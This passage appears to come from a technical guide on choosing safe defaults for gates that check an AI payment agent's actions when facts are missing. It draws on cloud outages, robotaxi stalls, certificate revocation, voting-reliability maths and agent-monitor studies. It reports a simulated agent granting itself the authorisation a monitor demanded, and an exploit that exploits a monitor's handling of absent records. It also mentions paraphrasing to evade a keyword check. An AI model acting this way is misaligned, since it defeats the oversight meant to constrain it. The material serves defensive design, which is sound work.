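An absent value now leaves `allow` undefined, so the default of false applies. Writing `allow if not input.sanctions_match` would reintroduce the fault. By default, Open Policy Agent also treats most errors inside its built-in functions as undefined, so a failed lookup can have the same effect as an absent field.

Monitors built for agents also need a convention for missing facts. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that treats any condition about an absent object as false, so a patient record that does not exist yet never counts as being in a forbidden place. In their own tests, the researchers found a way to exploit a gap of this kind. An agent could open a channel to a forbidden partner while no protected record existed, which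 broke no rule, and then create the record in a place the channel reached. Creating a record did not trigger the location check until the researchers fixed the flaw.

All three systems treat a missing value as something like "false". That is safe when a condition must be true for the action to proceed, but dangerous when a true condition blocks the action. The builder can find the dangerous cases by deleting each prohibition's inputs one at a time and checking whether the verdict changes from refuse to allow.

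### Two policy checks that stopped everything

Large operators have mostly seen the opposite failure, in which software crashed when it received a bad value. A crash usually has the same effect as failing closed, although nobody chose that behavior.

Google Cloud's Service Control checks each request from a customer's program for authorisation and for quotas, which are limits on use. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on the Service Control failure of June 12, 2025, which also disrupted Ventrata's checkout. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a new quota check. Engineers released it region by region, but the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared, so the gradual release never tested it. On June 12, someone inserted a policy with blank fields, and the data reached every region within seconds. The new code tried to use a missing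 value, which made Service Control crash and restart repeatedly around the world.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. The largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting tasks lacked randomised backoff, so they all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Google published its first notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down the system for publishing notices.

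Google has promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that requests still go through when one check breaks. This is clearly right for a quota, because a customer who exceeds a limit for an hour does Google little harm. But if an authorisation check fails open, it could expose one customer's data to another. Google did not specify which checks the promise covers.

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for a large number of websites. One of its products gives each visit a bot score, and website owners write rules that block low scores. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions filled the product's data file with duplicate entries. The software had a limit of 200 entries and normally used about 60, and the new file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the company was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a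 new one, so the same bad file met several different defaults on the same day:

| System | What it did without a usable value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New traffic software | Crashed and returned an error page | Visitors could not reach the sites |
| Old traffic software | Gave every visit a bot score of zero | Sites that blocked bots also blocked people, and sites without such rules noticed nothing |
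| Login service for companies' internal applications | Refused new logins and kept existing sessions | Most people could not log in, and nobody got in without authentication |
| Email filter, which lost one of its reputation sources | Carried on with the remaining evidence | It recognised spam less accurately, with no critical effect on customers |

A gate should avoid the old software's behaviour, because a score of zero looks like a normal value and the customers' rules acted on it as written. An error page at least shows that something is wrong. The login service failed safely, but with serious consequences for the people it locked out.

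The cause was hard to find because the system regenerated the file every five minutes, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. Websites recovered and failed again, and the engineers first suspected an attack. They ended the main outage at 14:30, about three hours after it began, by restoring an earlier version of the file.

Less than three weeks later, a missing value caused another Cloudflare outage. While changing filters to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability, engineers switched off an internal testing rule with a mechanism they had never used on that type of rule. The code skipped the rule as intended, then failed when it looked for the rule's missing result (Cloudflare, 2025). For about 25 minutes, customers who accounted for some 28 percent of the company's traffic served only errors. Cloudflare then announced that its software would respond to a corrupt file by returning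 to a known good state or passing traffic without a score, and that some customers would be able to choose whether to fail open or closed. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats this choice as one of many tradeoffs between security and reliability that engineers make, knowingly or not.

By May 2026, Cloudflare's software was designed to fall back first on the last known good configuration, which the company calls "fail stale". If none is available, the software fails open or closed. Cloudflare chooses which in advance for each case, based on whether a reduced service is better than none. In the company's example, the November failure, the software would now reject the unreadable file and keep the old one. If the old one had disappeared, it would let traffic through unscored. Cloudflare also tries each new file on a small share of traffic first.

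This order works for a bot detector because yesterday's file is nearly as good as today's and an unscored visit does little harm. It doesn't work for a payment freeze, because the last known good value is almost always "no freeze", and a gate that fell back on it would keep allowing payments during the emergency the freeze is meant for.

### When stopping does the harm

Refusing an action is safe only if the situation doesn't change while the action waits. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution from the company's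 early days. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and each waiting car stood still until somebody answered.

Fortune (2025) reported that some of the robotaxis stopped in the middle of junctions, so other drivers had to swerve around them. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts more than 1,500 stalled cars, at least 63 of which people had to retrieve by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Stanford CIS notes that some of the robotaxis blocked each other, which is hard to resolve when each car's request is handled without considering the others.

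Asking a person had worked in smaller power cuts, but it failed here because one event removed the same fact from hundreds of cars at once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide at the time of a city hearing in March. If all 70 were free and each request took a minute, 1,500 simultaneous requests would take more than 21 minutes to handle. The people who could have cleared the streets also had to wait, and one of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders.

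Waymo's main correction lets a person make one decision about a power cut instead of hundreds about individual dark traffic lights. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that a company manager told the hearing Waymo can now inform its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars don't need to send a request at each dark light.

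The payment agent could have the same problem. Suppose the budget feed fails and the gate sends every payment to a clerk, who needs three minutes for each. The agent proposes 60 an hour and the clerk completes 20, so after an eight-hour day 320 payments are waiting, and the clerk has probably begun to approve them without looking. The gate should count how many requests lack the same fact. Once the count passes a small limit, the gate should stop sending individual payments to the clerk and refer the feed failure to someone responsible for deciding what to do about it.

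A blocked liquidation shows how waiting can increase a loss. The earlier loan of 12,000 dollars against 10 ether becomes due for liquidation when ether falls below 1,500 dollars. Suppose the oracle stops reporting at 1,600 dollars and the market then drops to 1,000. A contract that blocks every action without a current price won't sell the collateral, which is now worth 10,000 dollars, so the lenders are short by 2,000. A sale just below 1,500 would have covered the whole debt. Using the last good price would be worse, because at 1,600 the contract would still liquidate nothing and would also lend new borrowers up to 1,280 dollars against each ether, which is now worth only 1,000.

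The solution is to give different actions different defaults. A lending contract that lacks a price can refuse new loans and collateral withdrawals, which increase the lenders' risk, but still accept repayments and additional collateral, which reduce that risk and don't require a price. Choosing a default for liquidation is harder because liquidation protects the lenders if the price has fallen but wrongs the borrower if it hasn't. Liquidation is therefore the action that most justifies paying for an independent backup oracle.

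When all five feeds are down, the payment agent should still be able to cancel a queued payment or report a suspicious invoice, but not send money. Which action is safer can depend on circumstances. Stopping reduces the danger from a car that cannot interpret what lies ahead, but stopping in the path of an ambulance creates a new danger.

### Attackers who silence a feed

At KelpDAO, the attackers flooded the honest nodes with traffic because they knew the verifier would then rely on the altered ones. Web browsers had a similar weakness for many years, and their makers knew about it.

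A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain web address. If a thief copies the key, the issuer revokes the certificate. Browsers used to check with the issuer whether a certificate was still good, using a protocol called OCSP, and most connected anyway if no answer came. Browser makers chose this because issuers' servers were sometimes slow or unreachable, and because many hotel and airport networks block all other traffic until the visitor has logged in, so a browser that required an answer could have refused to open the login page.

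But a thief can use a stolen key only by getting between the victim and the real website, and from there the thief can usually block the query to the issuer too. The check therefore worked except during the attacks it was meant to stop. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared it in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Google then turned the queries off by default in Chrome.

Three changes have largely replaced online revocation checks. First, browsers now receive revocations in advance. Chrome downloads a selection of important ones, and in 2025 Firefox began using CRLite, a compressed record of nearly all revocations that the browser can search without contacting a server. Second, websites can fetch a recent signed statement from the issuer and present it with the certificate, although few ever required browsers to reject the certificate without one. Third, certificates expire sooner,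 because industry rules cut the maximum lifetime from 398 to 200 days in March 2026 and will reduce it to 47 days in 2029. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, closed its OCSP service in August 2025.

These changes removed the need for browsers to query a certificate's revocation status during connection, when the attacker controls the network. They did not make browsers fail closed when such a query goes unanswered. To hide a revocation from Firefox, an attacker now has to block its updates beforehand and keep blocking them, and even then the certificate eventually expires.

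A payment gate can borrow both ideas. It can keep a local copy of the sanctions list instead of querying it for each payment, and it can give each approval an expiry date so that the permission ends if nobody renews it. Whatever default the builder chooses, they need to test it against someone who causes the gap on purpose. If the gate fails closed, that person can stop the company's payments, which a blackmailer might want to do. If the gate uses the last good value, the person can wait until that value is favourable before causing the gap. For example, an employee who has just entered a false refund could cut off the budget feed so that the gate keeps the inflated balance. The gate should therefore raise an alarm immediately when a gap begins just after a fact has changed in somebody's favour.

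### Monitors that can be unsure

A gate that can answer only "allow" or "refuse" can't show when a judgement is uncertain. The monitor that Kekatos and colleagues built has four verdicts: satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. The two "presumably" verdicts mark judgements that rest on a rule of thumb. For instance, a document with an official marking is certainly a patient record, while an unmarked text that contains typical medical details is only presumably one.

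The simulated agent plans medical evacuation flights and shares patient records with hospitals. The monitor has three parts, which check where aircraft and records may go, the order and timing of events, and the wording of texts. It uses the most severe of the three verdicts. It blocks definite violations and, by default, sends presumed violations to a human operator. Under a stricter policy, it blocks presumed violations too.

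Kekatos and colleagues tested both policies on nine attacks and nine harmless sequences. The default policy let one attack through because the monitor recognised the record only from its wording and referred the case to the operator. The stricter policy stopped all nine attacks. Neither policy refused a harmless sequence, but nine cases are too few to show that the stricter policy never would. The text check used a fixed list of words, so "presumably" had no known error rate, and an attacker could avoid the check by paraphrasing.

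A larger experiment measured how refusals affect the work. In 400 simulated missions, a scripted planner that had not been given the rules looked for the fastest evacuation. If it was refused because the destination was wrong, it tried the next hospital, and if it was refused because an authorisation was missing, it requested one and tried again. In 79 missions, no hospital that the rules allowed was reachable, so a correct monitor had to let the mission fail.

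| Result over 400 missions | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Missions that broke a rule | 77% | 0% |
| Missions that delivered the record | 100% | 85% |

The monitor refused something in 308 missions. The planner still found a permitted solution in 248 of them, which took a median of two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning. It found none in the other 60, all of which had no permitted hospital within reach. The records for the remaining 19 of the 79 presumably contained no patient details, so the sharing rule did not apply.

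The 15-point drop in deliveries therefore comes from the rules themselves, not from mistaken refusals. A payment agent will also get tasks that its rules make impossible. If a supplier really is on the sanctions list, no number of retries will produce a permitted payment, and the agent should report the failure and stop. The refusal message has to show whether the gate refused because a fact was missing, in which case another attempt may be worth making, or because a fact forbade the payment.

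No presumed verdict occurred in the 400 missions, because every protected record carried an official marking. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can work around clear refusals, but not how well it copes with uncertain ones or how often an operator would decide them correctly. The planner was also a simple script. In a much smaller test with a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, the monitor prevented every violation but refused more calls per harmless episode (4.6 on average) than per episode with an attack (2.4).

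When the monitor refused an action for lack of an authorisation, the agent could issue the authorisation itself and continue, because its tools included the one that grants them. Kekatos and colleagues corrected this by recording who grants each authorisation and ignoring any that the agent grants. A gate that explains which fact is missing is more useful to an honest agent, but only if the agent cannot create that fact itself.

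### Defaults for the payment agent

The company can now add a default to each fact in its inventory. As before, the figures are examples.

| Missing fact | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining budget | Allow payments up to 200 dollars from a reserve of 500 dollars per team, and hold the rest | Finance can correct a small overspend, and the ledger has already set the reserve aside |
| Supplier's bank account | Use the last verified number for one day if it has not changed for three months, otherwise hold the payment | An account changes once in several years, and a thief gains nothing from preserving the supplier's old one |
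| Approval of the invoice | Ask the approval system again, then hold the payment and notify the manager | Nobody else can supply the fact, and a manager's email would be easy to forge |
| Sanctions status | Hold the payment | An illegal payment cannot be put right afterwards, and the supplier can wait |
| Payment freeze | After 90 seconds of silence, act as if a freeze were in force and alert finance | Whoever caused the emergency may also have cut off the feed |

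The rule for the bank account can fail if a clerk has just discovered that the stored number belongs to a thief, because the gate's copy still lists it as verified. The three-month condition makes this unlikely, but a company with a history of such fraud might hold these payments as well.

The default for the freeze is the most disruptive, because a fault in one small settings service stops all payments. The company therefore needs an emergency procedure. Two finance managers could confirm by telephone that no freeze exists and sign a statement saying so, which the gate would accept for one hour. People would then make one decision an hour instead of sixty, and the permission would expire if they forgot about it.

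An emergency procedure must not depend on the system that has failed. Cloudflare protects its own tools with its own products, so a network-wide outage could lock out the engineers who have to repair the network. The company has since built backup routes into 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them with it in April 2026. If the two finance managers sign in through the same login service as the approval system, one outage could stop approvals and also prevent the managers from signing the statement.

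## Calculating the cost of redundancy and refusal

The payment agent's defaults rest on guesses about which mistake costs more. A short calculation can replace some of these guesses. The payment agent's figures are still illustrative, and a real company would substitute its own.

### When refusing is cheaper than allowing

Suppose a needed fact is missing. Let p be the chance that the rule would forbid the action if the gate had the fact, c the cost of a false refusal and L the loss from a false allow. Allowing the action costs pL on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p)c. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

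pL > (1 − p)c, which is the same as p > c/(c + L)

The company's agent makes 10,000 payments a month, and a fact is missing for 0.5 percent of them, or 50 payments. The rule would forbid 1 percent of those 50, an average of one payment every two months. A false refusal costs 40 dollars in staff time and late fees.

| Monthly cost of handling the 50 payments | A false allow loses $20,000 | A false allow loses $2,000 |
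|---|---|---|
| Refuse if p is above | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Allow all 50 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse all 50 | $1,980 | $1,980 |
| Have a clerk check all 50 | $1,750 | $850 |

With p at 1 percent, refusing and allowing cost the same when the possible loss is 3,960 dollars. Refusing is better when the loss is larger, such as 20,000 dollars, and allowing is better when it is smaller, such as 2,000. If a false allow loses the whole payment, the gate could hold payments above 3,960 dollars and release smaller ones.

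If a check costs 15 dollars and the clerk catches nine of ten forbidden payments without stopping any legitimate ones, as assumed in the last row, the clerk is the cheapest choice in both columns. This holds only if the clerk has another way to find the missing fact and enough time to use it.

The cost of refusals also depends on how many actions are refused and for how long. A supplier will probably tolerate a day's delay, but may stop deliveries after two weeks. When one failed feed blocks hundreds of actions at once, as happened with Waymo's stalled cars, the total harm can be much greater than the usual cost of one refusal multiplied by the number of blocked actions.

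### When somebody causes the gap

The 1 percent comes from ordinary outages, so it is a poor guide to outages caused by a thief. Suppose the gate allows 2,000-dollar payments whenever the approval system doesn't respond. A thief floods that system with traffic and submits ten false invoices alongside 50 ordinary ones. About 17 percent of the payments in that outage are forbidden, far above the 2 percent threshold, and the company loses 20,000 dollars. Allowing payments had saved it 980 dollars a month compared with refusing them, so one attack cancels about 20 months of savings.

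The value of p depends on the gate's default, so a longer record of outages would not solve this problem. While the gate refuses, a thief gains no payment by silencing the approval system, and the company's records show few forbidden payments during outages. If the company relies on those records and switches to allowing, it gives thieves a reason to silence the system that they did not have when the data was collected.

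If an outsider or a dishonest employee could suppress a fact, the company should therefore replace the average loss with the most they could take before a person intervenes. Limiting the total the gate may release during an outage caps that amount, regardless of p.

### Three sources and three voting rules

More sources can reduce both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, depending on how the gate combines their answers. Suppose three independent sources each report whether a supplier's bank account is the right one. Each source confirms a wrong account 1 percent of the time and rejects a right one 2 percent of the time.

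If the gate requires two permissions out of three, a false allow needs two or three sources to be wrong together:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 percent

The same method gives the other rates. The monthly costs are based on three assumptions: 100 of the 10,000 payments are forbidden, each false allow loses 20,000 dollars, and each false refusal costs 40 dollars.

| Rule | False allows, as a share of forbidden payments | False refusals, as a share of legitimate payments | Monthly cost of errors |
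|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 1% | 2% | $27,920 |
| All three must permit | 0.0001% | 5.9% | $23,290 |
| Two of three must permit | 0.03% | 0.12% | $1,065 |
| Any one may permit | 3% | 0.0008% | $59,400 |

Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates false allows, but it means any one source can block a legitimate payment. Letting any one source permit the payment has the opposite effect and is worse than using a single source. Only the two-of-three rule reduces both false allows and false refusals compared with a single source. With these figures, unanimity would be cheaper only if a false allow cost more than about 770,000 dollars.

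Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems compare the same rules. Their main standard, IEC 61508, covers electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. They write a voting rule as "M out of N", where M is how many of the N channels must work to carry out the safety function. For a gate, the safety function is refusing. With three sources, unanimous permission is therefore one-out-of-three voting, because one working source is enough to refuse. "Any one may permit" is three-out-of-three, because all three sources must refuse to block an action.

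### When sources share their faults

The figures for three sources assume that the sources err independently. IEC 61508 requires engineers to include common-cause faults in their reliability calculations, usually with the beta-factor model. This model divides each component's failures into independent and shared failures, and β is the fraction that are shared.

Suppose 10 percent of the wrong permissions are shared. Each source still wrongly permits 1 percent of forbidden payments, but 0.1 percent now comes from a fault that affects all three at once, and 0.9 percent is independent. For the two-of-three rule, the rate becomes approximately

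0.001 + 3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 percent

| Rule | False allows if all faults are independent | False allows if 10% are shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three must permit | 0.0001% | 0.10% |
| Two of three must permit | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Any one may permit | 3.0% | 2.8% |

False allows rise about fourfold under the two-of-three rule and a thousandfold under unanimity, which is now barely safer than two-of-three. Unanimity would now pay only if a false allow lost about 950,000 dollars. The slight fall in the last row occurs because a single fault is enough to defeat that system. One fault that hits every source at once therefore does no more harm than a fault in one of them, and it replaces several separate chances of failure. A customer with a four-out-of-four shutdown system asked exida, a company that assesses safety equipment, about the same puzzling result.

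Adding more sources cannot bring the rate of false allows below the shared 0.1 percent. Moving from three sources to five, with a majority of three, would save the company only about 900 dollars a month. If each source costs 1,500 dollars a month to run, the two extra sources cost more than three times what they save.

#### How large the shared fraction is

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) collects the published ranges for β. IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 questions, covering topics such as physical separation and staff training, that gives a β of 0.5 to 5 percent for the logic unit and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and valves. An older method, from 1987, allows 0.01 to 30 percent.

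Hauge and colleagues then reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They recommended values between 11 and 20 percent, depending on the equipment, compared with the 5 to 7 percent assumed in the industry's handbook. Earlier calculations therefore probably overstated how much safety redundant equipment provides.

Even good records leave β uncertain. In one study of level sensors, 54 had failed without automatic warning, 13 of them in three shared events that disabled nine, two and two sensors. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24 percent. Counting each event as a pair of failures gives 13 percent, and a method that accounts for group size gives 18 percent. The model is also crude because it assumes a shared fault disables every component. The Norwegian method adds correction factors for faults that affect only some components. These factors matter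 when a gate requires unanimity, because one unaffected source can still refuse.

These values describe valves and detectors, and a company's data feeds may share more or fewer of their failures, so the builder can calculate the result for several values of β. Under the two-of-three rule, false allows are 0.04 percent if β is 1 percent, 0.22 percent if it is 20 percent and 0.31 percent if it is 30 percent. The draft third edition of the standard's second part, on which voting closed in November 2026, introduces requirements on common-cause failures, according to the IEC's list of changes.

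#### Testing more often instead of adding sources

Safety engineers derive a component's error rate from how often it fails and how long each failure stays hidden. If a source develops a hidden fault once in 1,000 days on average, and someone tests it every 20 days, each fault stays hidden for about ten days on average, so the source is faulty about 1 percent of the time.

For two components, either of which can trigger the shutdown, exida gives a simplified formula:

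average chance of failure = (λT)²/3 + λ_shared × T/2

Here λ is the rate of independent faults, λ_shared is the rate of shared faults, and T is the time between tests. If a tenth of the faults are shared and tests are 20 days apart, the independent term is about 0.01 percent and the shared term is 0.10 percent. Testing every two days reduces the shared term to 0.01 percent. Adding sources with the same weakness could not achieve this reduction. More frequent testing helps only if the test can reveal the shared fault.

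#### Language models share far more

Most of the industrial values are small compared with those for language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. They measured the correlation between the models' errors, which is close to β when errors are rare. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Pairs of these models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have been.

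The three models were right 92 percent of the time on average. Independent voters with that accuracy would reach about 98 percent by majority, but the actual majority reached 93.3 percent. Hossain and colleagues also convert correlation into an equivalent number of independent voters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 3 models and a correlation ρ of 0.56, the votes are worth 1.4 independent voters. Five smaller models, each prompted in two ways, gave ten votes with a correlation of 0.21, worth about 3.5 independent voters. This number measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how accurate the majority will be. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, less often than the three leading models.

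More voters did not help on legal questions either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Switching to better models may therefore reduce errors without making the remaining errors more independent.

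### What extra sources cost

A gate that needs every feed is available less often with each feed added. If each of five feeds is down 0.1 percent of the time, and their outages don't overlap, at least one is down 0.5 percent of the time. That would account for the 50 payments a month with a missing fact. If the company triples every feed and requires all 15 to answer, at least one is down 1.5 percent of the time, which affects about 150 payments a month.

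Waiting for every source also makes the gate as slow as the slowest one. If each of three sources takes more than a second on 1 percent of queries, the gate waits more than a second about 3 percent of the time. Under the two-of-three rule, the gate can decide as soon as two answers match, so one slow source delays a payment only when the other two disagree. Coordination also takes time, but the slowdown can be modest, as with the budget locks in Peng and Wu's MasuGate.

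Every source also needs credentials, monitoring and somebody who understands it. Using sources of different designs makes shared faults less likely, but Hauge and colleagues warn that technicians then work on each type less often and become less familiar with it. This can lead to human errors. For example, the company might forget to renew the login for a rarely used bank-verification service and discover the mistake only when the main source fails.

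### People who go around the gate

The largest indirect harm may be that people stop using the gate. German accident insurers have studied this problem with machine guards, such as an interlocked door that stops a press when somebody opens it. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues questioned about 1,000 safety experts and investigated about 200 machines. The insurers' association DGUV reports that, according to the experts, people had permanently or temporarily tampered with the protective devices on at least 37 percent of stationary industrial machines, often to make work simpler or faster.

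A later survey suggests the practice is still common. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports the answers of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, surveyed between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that workers defeat the guards on 27.2 percent of machines, and on 10 percent permanently. About a quarter knew of a resulting accident in a company they worked for or supervised. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) cites an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year. The percentages are personal estimates from volunteers whom the insurers recruited through trade fairs, journals and social media, so the apparent improvement since 2006 is uncertain.

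Respondents most often linked disabled guards to troubleshooting (63 percent), followed by machine setup and repair, tasks in which a worker may need to watch moving parts closely. If the manufacturer provides no safe mode for such work, the worker has a reason to disable the guard. Movable guards, which get in the way, fared worst, with 45 percent of respondents saying that workers defeat them frequently or permanently, compared with 15 percent for devices such as light barriers.

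Half the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated guard. In companies where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33 percent of machines had defeated guards, compared with 22.9 percent in other companies. Tolerance may encourage tampering, but badly designed machines could also lead to both.

For the payment agent, the equivalent of a disabled guard is a spare bank login that staff use when the gate blocks an urgent invoice. Unanimous voting would produce about 580 false refusals a month, or 28 each working day. Only 15 percent of its refusals would be correct, compared with about 90 percent under the two-of-three rule, so staff would reasonably assume that the next refusal was mistaken.

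A small amount of bypassing cancels the benefit of the stricter rule. When 10 percent of faults are shared, unanimity prevents only one more false allow per 4,000 or so forbidden payments than the two-of-three rule does. If the extra refusals lead staff to send one forbidden payment in 4,000 around the gate, the company has more refusals but no fewer forbidden payments going through. An official emergency route that records who used it and why gives staff a better option than the spare login.

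#### Pilots and false terrain warnings

Airline pilots face a version of this problem with false facts that come from outside. Modern aircraft carry a system that compares their GPS position with a terrain map and announces "Pull up!" when the aircraft seems about to hit the ground. Near conflict zones, military transmitters broadcast counterfeit GPS signals (spoofing), mainly against drones and missiles. A passenger aircraft that picks up these signals may get a terrain warning at a safe altitude.

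GPS interference is now common on some routes. *GNSS RFI*, a presentation for Boeing (Murphy, 2026), reports symptoms on about 30 percent of 305,510 flights by 886 monitored aircraft, mostly between June 2024 and May 2025. Most of the affected flights lost the signal, which is at least noticeable, but 19 percent showed a false position or a similar error. In Murphy's diagram, one GPS receiver feeds the autopilot, displays, clocks and terrain warning. Some of these systems do little or nothing to check the signal against other instruments, so one false signal can affect many of them at once.

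According to slides from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the pilot must then either ignore the warning or carry out a mandatory evasive manoeuvre. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* reported in 2024 that false warnings had become routine, sometimes occurring hours after the spoofing, and that many crews were switching the system off. A working group whose findings appear on the website of the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, called the degraded terrain warning its greatest safety concern.

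In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (CNN, April 2026), Hunt quotes a commercial pilot who says crews sometimes have to silence the alarm. Hunt also cites an FAA guide's warning that trust in such systems is hard to regain. According to RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), the effects discussed in the FAA guide include delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts.

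*Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly this happens by putting 30 airline pilots in a flight simulator and triggering false terrain warnings as they came in to land. The simulated attack falsified the aircraft's radar altimeter readings, not its GPS, but the pilots heard the same kind of alarm. On the first approach, 20 of the 30 broke off the landing. By the end, 12 had switched the warning system off, and none of them would have trusted it later in the flight.

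In a second scenario, the collision-avoidance system, a last line of defence, gave the pilots false warnings about another aircraft. After four or five instructions to climb or descend, most switched it to a mode that gives no such instructions, and 11 eventually put it on standby. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks, which may have made them suspicious sooner.

Switching off the terrain alarm often seemed reasonable to pilots, since most were sure of their position when they did it, but the next warning may be real. Similarly, an attacker who cannot forge an approval could corrupt the payment agent's facts until its gate refuses so many good payments that somebody turns it off.

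### When a gate helps the agent succeed

A correct refusal can help an agent finish its task as well as avoid a loss, but the calculation so far has left out this benefit. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the booking software carries out any well-formed request even if the airline's policy forbids it. Without a gate, 78 percent of the agent's failures left the database wrong and produced no error message.

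Four small programs compared each proposed change with the policy and the current database before it happened. With these checks, GPT-4o-mini's share of successful attempts rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent over 250 attempts. In a repetition with 750 new attempts, it rose from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The share of tasks in which all five attempts succeeded rose from 8 to 26 percent. Zhang, Kweon and Han had found a similar improvement on these tasks with Qwen3-235B.

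A forbidden cancellation ruins the task because nothing later restores the booking. If the gate refuses the cancellation, the booking stays intact and the agent has a reason to try something else. In one task, a simulated customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. The gate checks the database rather than relying on the customer's claims. The agent succeeded in all 16 attempts with the gate and in at most one of 16 without it.

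Reddy and colleagues found clear limits:

- **Unnecessary gates:** In a retail version of the test, the shop's own software already rejected forbidden requests. Success went from 62.5 to 57.8 percent with gates, a difference that could be chance, although a bug in one gate did block some corrected requests.
- **Agents that don't recover:** In one airline task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.
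- **Stronger models:** GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but nobody has repeated that test, and three tasks in which the gates intervened went worse than before.
- **Errors in the gate:** The gates failed open if their own program crashed, so a bug could let a forbidden change through.

The gates also differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the correct solution to the task. All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but only two of the baggage gate's 42 were. In a test of five candidate gates, only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate.

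Of the baggage gate's 42 refusals, 2 were right, so p was about 5 percent. By the break-even rule, refusing those requests was worthwhile only if a wrong baggage change cost more than 20 times as much as a needless refusal. A mispriced suitcase probably doesn't cost that much, but a payment to a thief might. The payment company can apply the same test to each condition in its rule by comparing the share of that condition's refusals that turn out to be right with c/(c + L).

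## Testing the gate with bad facts and monitoring it in use

The researchers found the baggage gate's 40 mistaken refusals because they had the correct solution to every task. A company has no such answer key for its live payments, but it can make one for a test, using a method engineers call fault injection. The company sets the true facts itself, writes down the right verdict, and then corrupts one of the facts on its way to the gate.

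*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes software that records a clean run, including every answer the agent gets from its tools, then replays the run with one answer changed. After a repair, the developer replays the same fault to check whether the failure is gone.

Repeating the whole set matters because a repair for one fault may do nothing for another. On the weakest of five agents, retrying failed calls raised success on timeouts from three scenarios in ten to all ten, but success on stale data stayed at three or four in ten whatever the repair. On average, the agents handled 8.6 of ten timeouts correctly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 of ten stale, contradictory, wrong or silently empty answers, so a builder who tests only outages probably misses the faults that are harder to handle. The scores are only a rough guide, because these agents had no gate and Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data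 scenarios themselves.

### Six faults for each fact

The tester delays each fact in the inventory, drops it, leaves it stuck at an old value, replays an old message, falsifies it and makes two sources disagree about it. The expected verdicts below follow from the limits and defaults the imaginary company has already chosen.

| Fault | Payment freeze | Invoice approval |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold every message for 40 seconds, then declare a freeze. Payments may continue for 40 seconds, after which the gate refuses them. | Hold the approval system's answer for 30 seconds. The gate holds the payment and asks again. |
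| Drop | Block all messages while no freeze is in force. The gate allows payments until its last message is 90 seconds old, then refuses them and alerts finance. | Disconnect the approval system. The gate asks again, then holds the payment and notifies the manager. |
| Stuck | Cut the settings service off from its database, then declare a freeze there. The service must stop sending "no freeze", so the gate refuses within 90 seconds. | Insert a cache that repeats the first answer, then withdraw the approval. The gate rejects the repeated answer, which lacks the new query's random number. |
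| Replay | Record a signed "no freeze" message, block all new ones, declare a freeze and resend the recording. The gate refuses once the recording is 90 seconds old. | Submit an approval the gate has already accepted once. The gate refuses. |
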